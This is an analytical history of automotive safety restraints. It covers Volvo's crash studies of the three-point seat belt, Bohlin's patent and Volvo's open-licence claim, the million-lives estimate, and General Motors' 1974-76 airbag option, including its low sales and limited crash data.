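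The earlier paper is more likely to be right. Asberg (1973), in *A Statistical Traffic Accident Analysis*, studied Volvos less than five years old that crashed in Sweden over about twelve months ending in 1972. Only 28.5 percent of the cases with belts involved a retractor. If Volvo had fitted retractors to every Swedish car since 1968, the share should have been far higher. Only about 60 percent of the cars had rear belts, so Volvo cannot have fitted the rear belts of 1967 to every Swedish car either.

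Other Swedish drivers also had belts during Volvo's ten-year lead in standard front belts. The road authority estimated in 1962 that more than 60 percent of all cars in Sweden had some kind of belt in the front seats. Most of these were diagonal belts, whereas Volvo's buyers got three-point belts that were already installed.

### The study of 28,000 accidents

In 1967 Volvo published the first large study of how the belt performed, Bohlin's *A Statistical Analysis of 28,000 Accident Cases*. It compared 37,511 belted and unbelted people in the front seats of crashed Volvos. Almost every car had belts, but on average only 26 percent of the belts were in use. Belts reduced injuries by 0 to 90 percent, depending on the speed and the type of injury. In his 1977 summary, Bohlin put the overall reduction at more than 50 percent at lower speeds and about 50 percent at higher ones.

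Unbelted people died at all speeds, but no belted person died in an accident below 60 mph. The belts fully prevented ejection. They caused some slight injuries, mostly bruises and single cracked ribs.

About three-quarters of the 37,511 people were unbelted, and some belted people died at higher speeds. The Press' *Value of Belts* (1968), a New Zealand newspaper article on Volvo's findings, reports 51 deaths, three of them among people wearing belts, apparently too loosely. Popular accounts sometimes wrongly say that all 37,511 people wore belts and that none of them died.

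The newspaper's counts allow an estimate of the belt's effect on each kind of injury. The newspaper gives the total for slight injuries as 1,058, but its other figures add up only if the total was 1,898, so the table uses 1,898. The group sizes come from applying the 26 percent average to all 37,511 occupants.

| Injury | Belted (about 9,750 people) | Unbelted (about 27,760 people) | Reduction in risk |
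|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal | 3 | 48 | 82% |
| Serious | 73 | 423 | 51% |
| Slight | 284 | 1,614 | 50% |

The Dutch road-safety institute SWOV made its own calculation from Volvo's data and got similar results for deaths. SWOV's *Lap belts and three-point belts* (1975) reports a reduction in deaths of 83 percent for drivers and 80 percent for passengers, and a reduction in serious injuries of 40 percent for drivers and 67 percent for passengers.

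The figure for deaths is much less certain than it looks because it is based on so few cases. Three belted people died, compared with about 17 expected at the unbelted death rate, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the reduction runs from roughly 45 to 96 percent. SWOV made a similar point about the 60 mph threshold, which had greatly impressed other writers. A heavy truck that hits a car from the side can kill a belted person at low speed, and the sample probably lacked such a crash only by chance.

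The small number of deaths also casts doubt on a claim in Lemelson-MIT's *Nils Bohlin*, a short biography, that the 1967 report credited the belt with already saving thousands of lives. The counts imply that the belt saved about 14 lives in the sample.

### People who choose to buckle up

The comparison is also weak because people chose whether to wear a belt. Science Serving Society's *Occupant protection* defines a belt's effectiveness as the reduction in injuries if everyone went from not wearing it to wearing it and nothing else changed. But in Volvo's sample, older people wore belts more often, and they may also have driven more carefully. If so, part of the apparent benefit was a selection effect, meaning it came from who wore the belts and not from the belts themselves.

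Differences between people who wore belts and people who didn't could also have made the belt look less effective than it was. Older people, for example, are easier to injure. Asberg reports that in the 1967 study about 32 percent of people in rural areas, where speeds were higher, wore belts, compared with 24 percent in cities. Comparing people at similar speeds corrects for some of this bias, but not for differences in age or type of crash.

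Researchers later found a better method, described in *The Effectiveness of Safety Belts in Preventing Fatalities*. It compares the driver's risk of death with that of a passenger in the same crash. In an invented example, 100 drivers die for every 100 passengers when neither wears a belt, and 55 drivers die for every 100 passengers when only the driver does. The belt would then have reduced the drivers' risk by 45 percent, even if belted drivers tend to have milder crashes.

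This method still depends on knowing who wore a belt. Kahane (2018), in *A Preliminary Comparison of Seat Belt Use Coded in Crash Databases*, explains how false answers distort the results. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10 of 1,000 unbelted people and 5 of 1,000 belted people die, a reduction of 50 percent. If 200 unhurt people who wore no belt tell the police that they did, the groups become 800 unbelted and 1,200 belted, and the reduction appears to be 67 percent. Kahane checked 7,786 American vehicles against their electronic crash recorders and confirmed that databases had overstated belt use, especially among people with little or no injury. Laws that require belts give people a reason to lie. Sweden had no such law in 1967, so this problem was probably smaller in Bohlin's data.

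The US regulator, NHTSA, has long corrected its estimates for misreported belt use. It currently estimates that seat belts in the front seats of cars reduce the risk of death by 45 percent and the risk of moderate to critical injury by 50 percent. Bohlin's data give almost the same result for injuries. For deaths, NHTSA's figure is much more reliable than the reduction of about 80 percent in Volvo's sample, because it is based on far more deaths and includes this correction.

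Volvo's later studies also found a smaller effect on injuries overall. In Asberg's sample of 1,505 accidents, 17.4 percent of belted drivers suffered some injury, compared with 25.5 percent of unbelted ones, a reduction of 32 percent. Asberg thought the effect was lower than in 1967 partly because the new study counted even strains and scratches, and partly because it left out most accidents with low repair costs, which made the sample more severe. In frontal crashes, the reduction for drivers fell from 49 percent in the least severe group to 31 percent in the most severe. Bohlin's analysis of accidents from 1974 to 1976 put the reduction at 24 percent for all injuries and 68 percent for serious to fatal ones. Belts often turn a severe injury into a slight one, so counting everyone with any injury understates their value.

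### Was the three-point belt better than simpler ones?

All these figures compare wearing a belt with wearing none. Volvo's data could not show whether the three-point belt was better than a lap or diagonal belt, because nearly all its cars had the same type. Dutch drivers used all three types in similar numbers, so the Netherlands was a better place to compare them. SWOV collected data on about 22,000 drivers and their front-seat passengers in accidents between 1968 and 1971.

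| Belt | People in front seats | Life-threatening or fatal injury |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28,953 | 2.2% |
| Diagonal | 619 | 1.6% |
| Lap | 440 | 1.1% |
| Three-point | 621 | 0.8% |

SWOV concluded that any difference between lap and three-point belts was too small to justify preferring one. The Dutch transport ministry, which had commissioned the report, had a stake in this result because it was arguing internationally against a ban on lap belts. Bohlin objected that there were too few severe injuries to reveal a difference, and that SWOV's three-point group probably included many Y-type belts. The first objection is clearly right, because the percentages correspond to about five severely injured people in each group. But a British report cited by The Press also found little difference between three-point and diagonal belts.

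By the mid-1970s, crash data clearly showed that wearing a seat belt was safer than not wearing one. The evidence that Bohlin's three-point belt was better than simpler belts came mostly from mechanical reasoning and Volvo's own case files.

### Getting people to wear it

Volvo Cars acknowledges that customers were skeptical of the three-point belt at first. Even as standard equipment, the belt protected only people who fastened it. A belt that prevents 45 percent of deaths among its wearers would reduce deaths among all front-seat occupants by about 12 percent at the 26 percent use in Bohlin's sample, and by 41 percent at the 91.3 percent use that NHTSA reported in *Seat Belt Use in 2025* (2026).

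Seat belt use in Swedish Volvos rose to about 40 percent in 1971–72, and to about 70 percent in cars from the 1973 model year onward. Bohlin attributed the increase to retractors, which raised use by about 25 percent, and a "fasten seat belt" reminder, which raised it by 64 percent. In January 1975 Sweden made wearing a belt compulsory in the front seats, and use in Volvos reached about 95 percent.

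Bohlin also thought comfort explained why Volvo drivers wore belts more often than other drivers. In a 1978 American survey, 44.6 percent of Volvo drivers were wearing their belts, compared with 18.5 percent of all motorists whose cars had belts. Comfort may have helped, but people who cared about safety were probably also more likely to buy a Volvo.

The 1975 law allowed a partial check on the selection effect, because it made people who would not have chosen to wear belts wear them. Bohlin compared 2,969 Volvo accidents from before the law with 2,026 from after it. Belt use rose from about 50 percent to more than 90 percent, and the share of drivers with serious to fatal injuries fell by 45 percent, while the share of front passengers with such injuries fell by 67 percent. Injuries should not have fallen like this if belts had seemed to work only because careful people wore them.

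The national results were weaker. Sweden averaged 640 deaths a year among car occupants in the five years before the law and had 620 in 1975. Bohlin expected about 670 for 1976. A later official analysis, with data up to 1978, credited the law with a reduction of about 12 percent. Bohlin argued that the law had little effect because so many Swedes already wore belts. But that explanation should apply even more strongly to Volvo's occupants, who had worn belts more often than other Swedes before the law, yet their serious injuries fell much further.

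## The three-point belt patent and how the design spread

Volvo applied for a Swedish patent on Bohlin's belt on August 29, 1958. It applied for a US patent on August 17, 1959, four days after the first car with the belt reached a dealer. The US patent office granted patent 3,043,625 on July 10, 1962. The seventeen-year term would have let Volvo control the design in the United States until July 1979.

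Volvo's patent on the three-point belt was narrower than people often assume when they credit the company with saving a million lives by letting everyone use the belt for free. Other inventors also held patents on three-point belts.

### What the patent covered

Bohlin's American patent, *Safety belt* (1962), begins with the faults of belts that already joined a chest strap to a hip strap. These belts put much of the load on the seat's backrest, which could bend forward or break loose even in a slow collision, and they pressed down on the wearer's spine. Bohlin avoided both problems by anchoring the belt to the car rather than the seat.

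The patent has two claims, the numbered statements that define what the owner can stop others from making. The first covers a car with all of these parts:

- a mounting on the body of the car, about level with the wearer's shoulder
- a floor mounting on each side of the seat
- a chest strap and a hip strap that form a continuous sling
- a connector that fastens the junction of the two straps to the floor mounting on the side away from the shoulder mounting, so that the hip strap stays across the hip joints in a crash

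The second claim adds that the sling is a single length of strap, which slides through the connector. The German patent protected much the same arrangement, according to DPMA's *Sicherheitsgurt für Fahrzeuge* (2010).

A rival generally infringes a patent claim only by using every element in it, so lap belts, diagonal belts, and lap belts with a separate shoulder belt fell outside Volvo's patent. The Y-type belt arguably did too, because its straps met at a loose buckle that could ride up under load. A carmaker that wanted to avoid the patent could choose from several other belts, though Bohlin thought them all worse than his own.

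The Swedish Intellectual Property Office's *Life-saving invention* explains that the office was at first unsure whether even this narrow invention was new, because another type of three-point belt already existed, but it does not name the earlier belt. One candidate is an American design by Roger Griswold, which the US patent office listed among six earlier patents before granting Bohlin's. Another is a Swedish design by the Ottosson brothers, whose firm later became Klippan.

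Volvo has since largely conceded that the three-point belt was not a new idea. In a 2009 release quoted by the fact-checking site Truth or Fiction, it called the belt "geometrical perfection rather than a cutting-edge innovation" and contrasted its V shape with Griswold's Y. The belt maker Autoliv credits Bohlin with developing the belt but says the concept already existed.

### The Griswold patent, and Volvo's lawsuit

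Griswold applied for his patent in February 1951 and received it in June 1955. His co-inventor was Hugh De Haven, the crash researcher. Their main idea was a "common intersection", a single point beside the wearer where the shoulder and lap straps met. This idea was much broader than Bohlin's claim and could have covered most three-point belts.

Volvo came to own this patent as well. Volvo, Inc., almost certainly the carmaker's American company, sued the belt maker Cummings & Sander for infringing it. A district court held the patent invalid because the belt it covered would have been obvious to a skilled person by 1951. The court also found that if the patent had been valid, only one of the four belts in dispute, the Tulareloft 500, would have infringed it.

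Volvo appealed over the Tulareloft and lost in the Ninth Circuit in *Volvo, Inc. v. Cummings & Sander, Inc.* (1971). It argued that Griswold's belt was the first asymmetrical three-point belt, and that its joined straps kept people from wearing one part without the other. The judges replied that the patent's claims mentioned neither feature. Earlier inventors had patented lap belts, diagonal belts and double shoulder harnesses. They had also combined them, in the French belt of 1903 and in an American patent under De Haven's name for a diagonal strap with a separate lap belt. American courts applied a strict test to inventions that combined known parts, and the district court had found no new or unexpected result in this one.

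The case fits badly with the popular story, because Volvo was trying to enforce a patent on three-point belts against another manufacturer, around the time that American law began to require shoulder belts in new cars. The Ninth Circuit did not explain when or why Volvo had acquired the patent. Volvo may have bought it for protection, since it had sold three-point belts in the United States from 1963 and Griswold's patent might have covered them, but that would not explain why it sued.

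### The Ottosson patent

In Sweden, the Ottosson brothers' firm applied for a patent on a three-point belt in 1957, a year before Volvo did, and received it in 1961. Lindblads Autoservice, a competitor later renamed Autoliv, challenged the patent. According to Autoliv, the Ottossons lost it in 1965 after Lindblads showed that Saab's rally cars had used three-point belts before they applied.

Autoliv has an interest in this story because it is the successor to the firm that won, although Klippan also later became part of Autoliv. Bohlin supported the main fact when he wrote in 1981 that Saab had tried an experimental three-point harness for racing in 1956.

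From 1961 to 1965, a Swedish firm that wanted to make three-point belts had to consider two patents, Volvo's and the Ottossons'. Volvo's permission would not have protected it from a claim by the Ottossons. None of the histories covers how Volvo, which sold three-point belts throughout those years, dealt with the Ottossons' patent.

### Did Volvo open its patent to all?

In its 2009 fiftieth-anniversary release, Volvo Cars described an "open patent" that anyone could use for free. In the 2009 release quoted by Truth or Fiction, Volvo also said it "immediately" made the patent available to all carmakers. Volvo Group, the truck maker that once owned the car business, describes the design in *The three points that saved one million lives* as a gift to the industry "without payment or claims".

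None of these accounts cites a licence, public notice or letter from 1959 to 1965. They are company statements made about fifty or more years later, and independent retellings seem to depend on them. Truth or Fiction concluded that the free patent was "well-documented", but every source it listed for this dates from 2009 or later. It traced a widely shared quotation, about the belt having "more value as a free life saving tool", to a 2013 article on a British motoring site. Popular posts often present the phrase as Volvo's reasoning in 1959.

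Some earlier texts omit the claim of free use where one might expect it. Bohlin wrote in 1981 that most other carmakers had adopted Volvo's belt features "more or less", but did not mention licensing. Volvo's *For the Benefit of Mankind* (1999), part of its fortieth-anniversary press kit, covers a German patent office award, American jokes about seat belts and the thanks Bohlin received from survivors, but not free use. Volvo Cars' 2005 American release, *A Volvo Invention In All Cars*, also leaves it out. Bohlin's omission alone would mean little, since he was writing about engineering. The omission in the 2005 release is harder to explain, because its subject was how Volvo's belt had reached every other make.

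The accounts also disagree about whether the decision came in 1959 or later. Lemelson-MIT places it around 1963, when Volvo was making front belts standard on all its cars. Priceonomics, a web magazine, places it after the American patent of 1962 and adds that Volvo sent Bohlin on a world tour to promote the belt.

It is also unclear who could use the patent. One of the 2009 releases refers to anyone who wanted the design, and the other to all carmakers. Carmakers bought many of their belts from specialist suppliers. If the offer covered only carmakers, Volvo could have sued a supplier such as Cummings & Sander without breaking its promise.

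Some indirect evidence supports the claim. In that lawsuit Volvo relied on Griswold's patent, although Bohlin's was still in force. Volvo may have promised not to enforce Bohlin's patent, or the Tulareloft may have been a different kind of belt. Autoliv recounts its fight with the Ottossons but mentions no dispute with Volvo. Klippan switched to Volvo's layout in 1964, while the Ottosson patent was still valid, which would have been odd if Volvo had charged heavily for the design.

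All of this is consistent with a free licence, a cheap one, or a patent that Volvo did not enforce. Volvo probably let other firms use the belt without payment, but the terms and the date are unknown, so the claim is best attributed to Volvo.

### How the belt reached other cars

Other carmakers were slow to adopt the three-point belt. By 1961 more than three-quarters of new cars in Sweden had seat belts of some kind, according to DPMA, but Bohlin wrote that three-point belts were almost entirely confined to Volvos until the mid-1960s. Most other cars had the diagonal belt.

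Suppliers had already invested in that simpler design. The Ottossons' firm began making two-point belts for Vattenfall in its saddlery in 1956, according to Autoliv's *Seatbelts Development*. Autoliv reports elsewhere that Vattenfall also licensed Lindblads Autoservice to make its belt. According to Autoliv's *70 Years of Success*, Lindblads then won a test order for 4,000 belts from Renault and had to move production out of its founder's grandmother's attic.

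Klippan switched to Volvo's layout in 1964, which brought it to more cars. Saab generally took its belt designs from Klippan rather than developing its own, so it probably got the new layout from there too. Volvo in turn adopted an improvement from Autoliv. In two-door cars, the unused front belt could trip people climbing out of the back. Around 1965 Autoliv solved this with a swiveling sleeve at the end of the lap strap, which Saab also adopted.

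Swedish regulators then wrote much of Volvo's layout into law. The rules of July 1966 standardized the location of the anchor points and in practice excluded the Y-type belt. Bohlin said the rules adopted much of Volvo's thinking from 1959. At first they only determined which belts could be officially approved. But from the 1969 model year, every new car needed an approved three-point belt in the front seats, which made Volvo's layout the normal one in Sweden.

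| Country | Belts required in new cars | Wearing required | Belt use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Three-point belts in front seats, 1969 model year | 1975, front seats | About 80% in the average car by 1979 |
| United States | Lap and shoulder belts in front outer seats, 1968 | State by state, from about 1985 | 14% in 1984, 80% in 2004 |
| Germany | Safety belts, January 1974 | 1976, with a fine from August 1984 | About 60% before the fine, over 90% after it |

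Carmakers could meet the American law with separate lap and shoulder belts instead of Bohlin's design, and Detroit's carmakers mostly did so at first, although Lemelson-MIT describes the law as a rule for three-point belts. As late as 1976, Volvo had to ask the US regulator how rules that tested the lap and shoulder parts separately applied to its continuous-loop belt. Berndt (1976) replied for the agency in *FMVSS Interpretation*.

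Germany required belts in new cars fifteen years after Volvo made them standard in Scandinavia. It accepted lap belts in rear seats until July 2004, when three-point belts became compulsory on all seats.

### What made the difference

Free licensing alone cannot have been enough to spread the design. If Volvo opened the patent in 1959, almost no visible adoption followed for five years. Lemelson-MIT suggests a date around 1963, in which case Klippan switched within about a year and the licence looks more important. Without a dated document, neither account can be confirmed.

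A royalty would probably have been a small obstacle. In a hypothetical case, a 5 percent royalty on two $10 belts would have added $1 to the cost of a car. Carmakers had bigger worries, including the cost of the belts themselves and the risk that customers would dislike them. They could also study Bohlin's design without a licence, because the patent office had published it. Ford applied for a patent on a safety harness in 1964, and the Ottossons' firm received an American patent on a chest-and-hip belt in 1965. Both patents cite Bohlin's.

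Crash data came too late to explain the design's early spread. Klippan adopted the layout in 1964 and Sweden issued its new rules in 1966, before Volvo published its study of 28,000 accidents in 1967. Volvo Cars says it ran sled and crash tests of various belts before it launched the three-point belt in the United States in 1963, and these tests may have persuaded some engineers.

The study may have had more influence abroad. Bohlin wrote that it received substantial attention from regulators in the United States and Australia, and Lemelson-MIT credits it with helping to inspire the American requirement. But the requirement took effect in January 1968, so regulators and carmakers must have done much of the work before the study came out. The study more likely strengthened the case for shoulder belts than started it.

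Suppliers spread the design from one carmaker to another and made it more convenient to use. According to Autoliv's history, by 1964 Britax and Klippan were selling a belt with a retractor that locked under hard braking, and other firms were working on similar devices. Swedish regulators issued rules for retractors in December 1967 after manufacturers, who already had good ones and wanted official approval, strongly requested them.

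Regulation made the largest difference because it put belts in cars whose makers and buyers would not have chosen them. It also got people to wear them, which a patent licence could not have done. After Germany required belts in new cars and told people to wear them, use was still around 60 percent. A fine of 40 marks raised it above 90 percent.

Free licensing may still have made regulation easier, because a government would find it hard to require a design that one company could withhold from its competitors or charge them for. Sweden's 1966 rules favored Volvo's layout while the patent was probably still in force, and rivals would have had good reason to object if they had needed to pay Volvo. This is the best argument that the open patent mattered, but it is an inference, since none of the accounts of the Swedish rules mentions the patent.

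### The estimate of a million lives

The figure of a million lives comes from Volvo. The Los Angeles Times' 2002 obituary, *Nils Bohlin, 82; Swede Invented Lifesaving 3-Point Car Safety Belt*, attributes it to a then-recent estimate by a Volvo research team. In a footnote to its 2009 release, Volvo Cars calls the figure its own estimate, based on "general and in-house statistics on accidents and belt usage". The company gives no calculation in the release and admits that no globally coordinated statistics exist.

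Another Volvo Cars release puts the number at "many hundreds of thousands of lives", and the Swedish Intellectual Property Office also gives hundreds of thousands, citing Volvo's calculations. Priceonomics attributes the figure of one million to Britain's Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents. The society may have repeated it, but Volvo was using it by 2002.

A million lives saved is a plausible rough total for all seat belts. Over fifty years, that averages 20,000 a year worldwide. The National Inventors Hall of Fame's *Nils I. Bohlin* cites a federal estimate that belts save over 4,000 lives a year in the United States. Federal figures that Volvo Cars quoted in 2005 imply that universal belt use could have prevented about 12,000 American deaths a year between 1975 and 2000.

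But this total compares wearing a belt with wearing none, so it does not measure what Bohlin's design added. Without that design, many people would have worn another type of belt. As a rough guide to the difference, the lap belt in SWOV's Dutch accident data provided nearly four-fifths of the three-point belt's benefit against life-threatening or fatal injury, and the diagonal belt provided a little over two-fifths.

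If the same proportions held for Volvo's figure of a million lives, the three-point belt would have saved about 210,000 more lives than lap belts, or 570,000 more than diagonal belts. Neither number is reliable, because the Dutch groups were too small. The number for Bohlin's design alone would also be lower, since the alternatives included other three-point belts.

The free licence saved even fewer lives. Volvo Cars' *A heritage of safety innovations* states that over a million people were saved "as a result of Volvo Cars waiving its patent rights", but that would be true only if, without the waiver, nobody else would have fitted seat belts while Volvo held the patent or after it expired.

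Only 14 percent of Americans wore seat belts in 1984, five years after Volvo's patent would have expired. Most of the American lives that belts have saved were therefore saved when any carmaker could have copied the design for free anyway.

The free licence could have saved lives only by bringing the better belt into use sooner. Suppose, with invented numbers, that belts saved 5,000 lives a year worldwide in the 1970s, that a fifth of those lives depended on Volvo's layout, and that royalties would have delayed the layout by three years. The free licence would then have saved 3,000 lives. A longer delay, or a royalty dispute that held up a national mandate, would raise the estimate, but only very different assumptions would bring it close to a million.

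## General Motors' airbag option of 1974 to 1976

Most Americans in the early 1970s did not wear seat belts. Airbags were meant to protect everyone in the front seat without any effort on their part. GM was the first carmaker to sell them to the public, as an option on large Buicks, Oldsmobiles and Cadillacs of the 1974 to 1976 model years. It had tooled up to build 100,000 airbag cars a year but sold about 10,000 in three years. GM blamed a lack of customer demand, which seemed to fit "safety doesn't sell", a slogan left over from Ford's 1956 campaign.

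### How an airbag works

An airbag must fill before the driver reaches it, so the system has roughly 40 milliseconds to detect the crash and inflate the bag. Invention & Technology describes this sequence in driver's airbags of the 1990s, which evolved from GM's design.

Sensors at the front of the car register a violent deceleration, about the same as hitting a concrete barrier at 12 mph or a stopped car of similar weight at 24 mph. Another sensor, usually in the passenger compartment, must also close, which guards against a false alarm. An electric current then fires a small igniter, which sets off a propellant, usually sodium azide, that burns to produce nitrogen. A screen cools the gas and catches the cinders, and the bag breaks through its cover and fills to 2.3 cubic feet in about 30 milliseconds.

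The bag then has to empty, because a sealed bag would throw the driver back. As the driver sinks into it, the body's momentum pushes the nitrogen out through vents over another 45 milliseconds, which absorbs energy and slows the driver more gently than the steering wheel would. Airbags of this kind do not inflate in rollovers or in side or rear collisions.

### A bag in place of the shoulder belt

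GM called its airbag system the Air Cushion Restraint System. The cars had lap belts but no shoulder belts, because the airbag was meant to replace the shoulder belts. The government was pressing for passive restraints, so GM's engineers had to protect a driver who wore no belt.

In General Motors' airbag-equipped cars, a reinforced, energy-absorbing steering column and a knee restraint built into the dashboard took up 85 percent of the driver's forward momentum. The airbag mainly spread the remaining load evenly over the head and chest.

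GM gave front passengers a larger bag because they had no steering column in front of them and two might share a bench seat. The bag was filled with compressed gas and boosted by an explosive charge. The car had one crash sensor in the bumper and three on the body. The bags generally inflated only if two of the three more sensitive sensors closed at the same time. The fourth, set at 30 times gravity, fired an additional charge in the passenger bag during severe crashes. A capacitor powered the system for a tenth of a second if the crash destroyed the battery.

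Engineers already knew that airbags could seriously injure children. In 1969 Ford's chief body engineer, Stuart Frey, reported that child-size dummies with their faces too near an inflating bag had received the equivalent of fatal injuries. Ford, which had planned to offer airbags on its 1971 models, sent the design back for more work.

### From a million cars to ten thousand

GM scaled back its airbag plans several times before buyers could order the option. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Background Manual On The Occupant Restraint Issue* (1978) gives a chronology. The institute, a research body, advocated passive restraints throughout the dispute, but its dates come largely from letters and government filings.

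In August 1970 GM told the government that about a million of its 1974 cars could have airbags and that they would be standard on all its 1975 passenger cars. GM's president, Edward Cole, was the project's main backer. GM finished building its 1,000 test Chevrolets in February 1973. That August, Cole wrote to the Secretary of Transportation and cut the plan to no more than 150,000 cars. He blamed the government's rule-making and problems with GM's tooling.

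The rules had become hard for carmakers to plan for. In December 1972 a federal appeals court had sent the passive-restraint standard back to the regulator, NHTSA, to revise its test specifications. In the meantime, carmakers could comply by fitting an ignition interlock, which kept the engine from starting until people in the front seats had buckled up.

*NHTSA's Evaluation of Air Cushion Restraint System Effectiveness (ACRS)* (Mela, 1974) gives GM's new targets as 50,000 cars for 1974 and 100,000 for 1975. The first cars reached the market around January 1, 1974, several months into the model year. By May, Mela expected no more than 8,000 to be on the road at the end of the year. Cole retired in 1974, and in April 1975 GM told NHTSA that it would stop offering airbags after the 1976 models.

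NHTSA's *Final Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1984) counts 10,243 airbag-equipped cars in total, or 0.46 percent of the 2,208,354 cars sold in the lines that offered the option. Invention & Technology gives 10,321. GM's reduced plan would have required about one buyer in ten to choose the airbag, if sales of these models were similar each year. Slightly more than one in ten Ford buyers had chosen seat belts in 1956, but a belt cost about $5. The airbag cost $181 on a 1974 Buick and $300 on a 1976 Cadillac, according to Invention & Technology, while NHTSA gives a range of $225 to $315.

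### The crash record

The low sales also left too little crash data to determine how well airbags worked. Mela's office had expected data from about 12,000 crashes by August 1975, some 1,300 of them with injuries. By March 1978, all the airbag cars on American roads, including the test fleets, had been in only 185 reported crashes in which a bag inflated. Those crashes involved 267 front-seat occupants, four of whom died. Smith (1977), in *Air Bag Update*, concluded that 400 million miles of driving were still too few for valid statistics.

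People drew conclusions anyway, and their estimates differed enormously.

| Estimate | Crashes | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 1976 | Severe frontal | No restraint | 79% lower risk of death |
| NHTSA, 1977 | All | Expected injuries in similar cars | 58% fewer moderate or worse injuries |
| NHTSA, 1984 | Frontal | Similar cars in similar crashes | 24% fewer moderate or worse injuries, 38% fewer serious or worse |
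| NHTSA, 1984 | All | Similar cars with belts, worn or not | No reduction in deaths |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different crashes. The institute looked only at severe frontal collisions, where an airbag does the most good, and left out children aged two or younger. NHTSA's 1977 figure may be too favorable because owners, police and dealers may not have reported every injury in an airbag car. That same year, GM told the government that it saw no very distinct difference in deaths and aggravated injuries between drivers whose bags had inflated and drivers with no restraint. GM was opposing a mandate at the time, and the institute was campaigning for one.

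NHTSA's 1984 death count is the most complete. The agency matched the identification numbers of the cars GM had sold to the public against a national register of fatal crashes. It found ten front-seat deaths in about 84,000 car-years (a car-year is one car on the road for one year). Similar cars with ordinary belts had the same death rate, so the estimated benefit of the airbags was zero.

NHTSA's estimate of zero reduction in deaths is very weak evidence about the airbags' effect. If the bags had prevented 30 percent of deaths, the agency would have expected seven deaths instead of ten, and chance can easily produce a difference of three. Its 90 percent confidence interval ran from a 70 percent increase in deaths to a 46 percent reduction. Belt use in the comparison cars was also unusually high at first because many had interlocks, while only 17 percent of people in the airbag cars, and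 none of the ten who died, wore their lap belts.

NHTSA therefore studied crashes of ordinary cars to determine which deaths an airbag could have prevented. One of its analysts sorted 846 front-seat deaths by direction of impact, speed, ejection and damage to the passenger compartment, and judged that airbags would have saved 23 to 28 percent of the victims. The agency used several such studies to estimate that an airbag without a belt was 20 to 40 percent effective at preventing deaths, which was less than its estimate for a lap and shoulder belt in use.

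In *Restraint Performance of the 1973-76 GM Air Cushion Restraint System*, Mertz (1988) reviewed the serious injuries and found that many had happened in minor or moderate frontal crashes that left the passenger compartment intact. Tests with dummies and animals indicated that such injuries could occur when a person was close to the bag as it inflated. If somebody's chest is against the cover, the bag cannot unfold, and the gas pressure drives the cover into the chest.

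GM researchers later blamed the inflating airbags for two of the first four deaths. One victim was a seven-week-old baby, unrestrained on the front seat, who slid forward when the driver braked before the crash. The other was a driver found slumped over the wheel after hitting a tree. In 1976 the Secretary of Transportation, William Coleman, had attributed the baby's death to striking the dashboard and called the cause of the driver's death uncertain. Mertz calculated that an airbag might prevent half of all serious injuries in frontal crashes if engineers could stop it from badly hurting people who sat too close.

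### Why so few people bought one

Almost none of this evidence existed when the cars were on sale, so buyers had to rely on what GM and its dealers told them. The main investigation of this marketing is Booz, Allen and Hamilton's *A Retrospective Analysis of the General Motors Air Cushion Restraint System Marketing* (1983), which drew on programme documents and interviews with dealers and consumers. NHTSA commissioned it to support its own airbag efforts, so the agency had reason to hope the study would find mistakes that a carmaker could correct. The interviews also took place seven years or more after the events.

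According to NHTSA's summary, GM presented the airbag as a comfort and convenience item that freed people from the shoulder belt. But consumers feared that the bag would go off by accident or block their view, and that replacing it would be expensive and troublesome. GM's sales material did not settle these fears. It had not helped that an airbag failed in front of the press during a public test in May 1972. The supplier, Eaton, blamed obsolete, leftover parts.

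Buyers who ordered the airbag also had to give up the tilting steering wheel, a popular option on these expensive cars. Hardly anything except a warning light on the dashboard indicated that the car had an airbag, so neither the owner nor the salesperson could show it off.

Price mattered too, though it is hard to say how much. In a 1983 survey for GM, 35 percent of new-car buyers said they would favor a rule putting airbags in their next car at an extra $320. In a survey for the insurers' institute, 42 percent preferred an airbag at $350 to an ordinary belt. NHTSA criticized the wording of both surveys. Even so, price alone cannot explain the gap between these answers and sales of 0.46 percent. GM dealers later testified that they often had to discount cars with airbags or automatic belts by at least the price of the device, which suggests that some customers would not take an airbag even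 at no extra charge.

GM was probably losing money on the option. NHTSA estimated in 1984 that a full front system would have to sell for about $1,500 if suppliers made 10,000 a year, but only $320 if they made a million. GM sold around 3,400 a year, at prices equal to roughly $450 to $550 in 1982 money. If the estimate is even roughly right for GM's system, the company was charging far less than each one cost, and only much larger sales or a mandate could have closed the gap.

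The interlock is a poor explanation for the low sales, because it should have helped the airbag. Drivers hated the interlock, and Mela reports a suspicion that some people were choosing airbag cars precisely to escape it. Congress removed that reason to buy when it ended the interlock requirement in 1974. Invention & Technology argues, however, that the interlock soured the public on safety equipment in general.

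Dealers were the only people who could have answered buyers' questions. The consultants found that a dealer's initial attitude to the airbag was strongly linked to how well it sold at that dealership. Some enthusiastic dealers came to regret stocking the cars, but no skeptical dealer became enthusiastic. These findings suggest that reluctant dealers held sales back. They could also mean that dealers correctly guessed what their customers wanted, or that those who had sold few of the cars remembered doubting the airbag from the start.

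### Did GM want the option to fail?

The Wall Street Journal accused GM and its dealers of discouraging airbag sales, according to Invention & Technology, which calls the charge "bizarre" because GM had spent so much on engineering. But that spending is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of it came while Cole was president and a mandate seemed close. By 1975 GM still had a reason to sell airbags, since it had idle tooling. It also had reasons not to try very hard, because Cole had gone, the government kept postponing the rule, and a popular airbag option would have strengthened the case for a mandate.

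Ralph Nader made the most forceful case against the company in newspaper advocacy columns. In *The Air Bag Dust*, he praised GM's engineers and accused its leaders of using inflated prices to avoid the airbag. In 1977, GM had estimated a price of $193, while the government estimated $112. By about 1980, GM's president, Pete Estes, was quoting around $600 at a volume of 200,000 cars. Estes told Nader that the problem was "economics" and that GM had not dropped the airbag. Judging by NHTSA's later estimates, $600 seems high for that volume but not absurd, since the agency expected about the same price at 100,000 cars a year.

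GM then canceled a plan to put airbags in its large 1982 cars. Its spokesman said the company could not afford parallel tooling programs for 1982 and 1983. Nader reports this explanation in *Is GM Full of Hot Air?* and dismisses it as a pretext.

GM's defense of its 1970s airbag program has some merit. The rules did keep changing, GM had little crash data, and it had put a sophisticated system on sale when no other carmaker would. Cole, who signed the letter cutting production, still favored airbags in a 1976 interview, so the cut is weak evidence that GM deliberately undermined the airbag. But "insufficient demand" cannot explain a cut made months before the first sale. GM's instructions to dealers and its advertising budget for the option might show whether it deliberately undersold the airbag. Without them, it is safer to conclude that GM neglected the option.

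### What the sales show about demand

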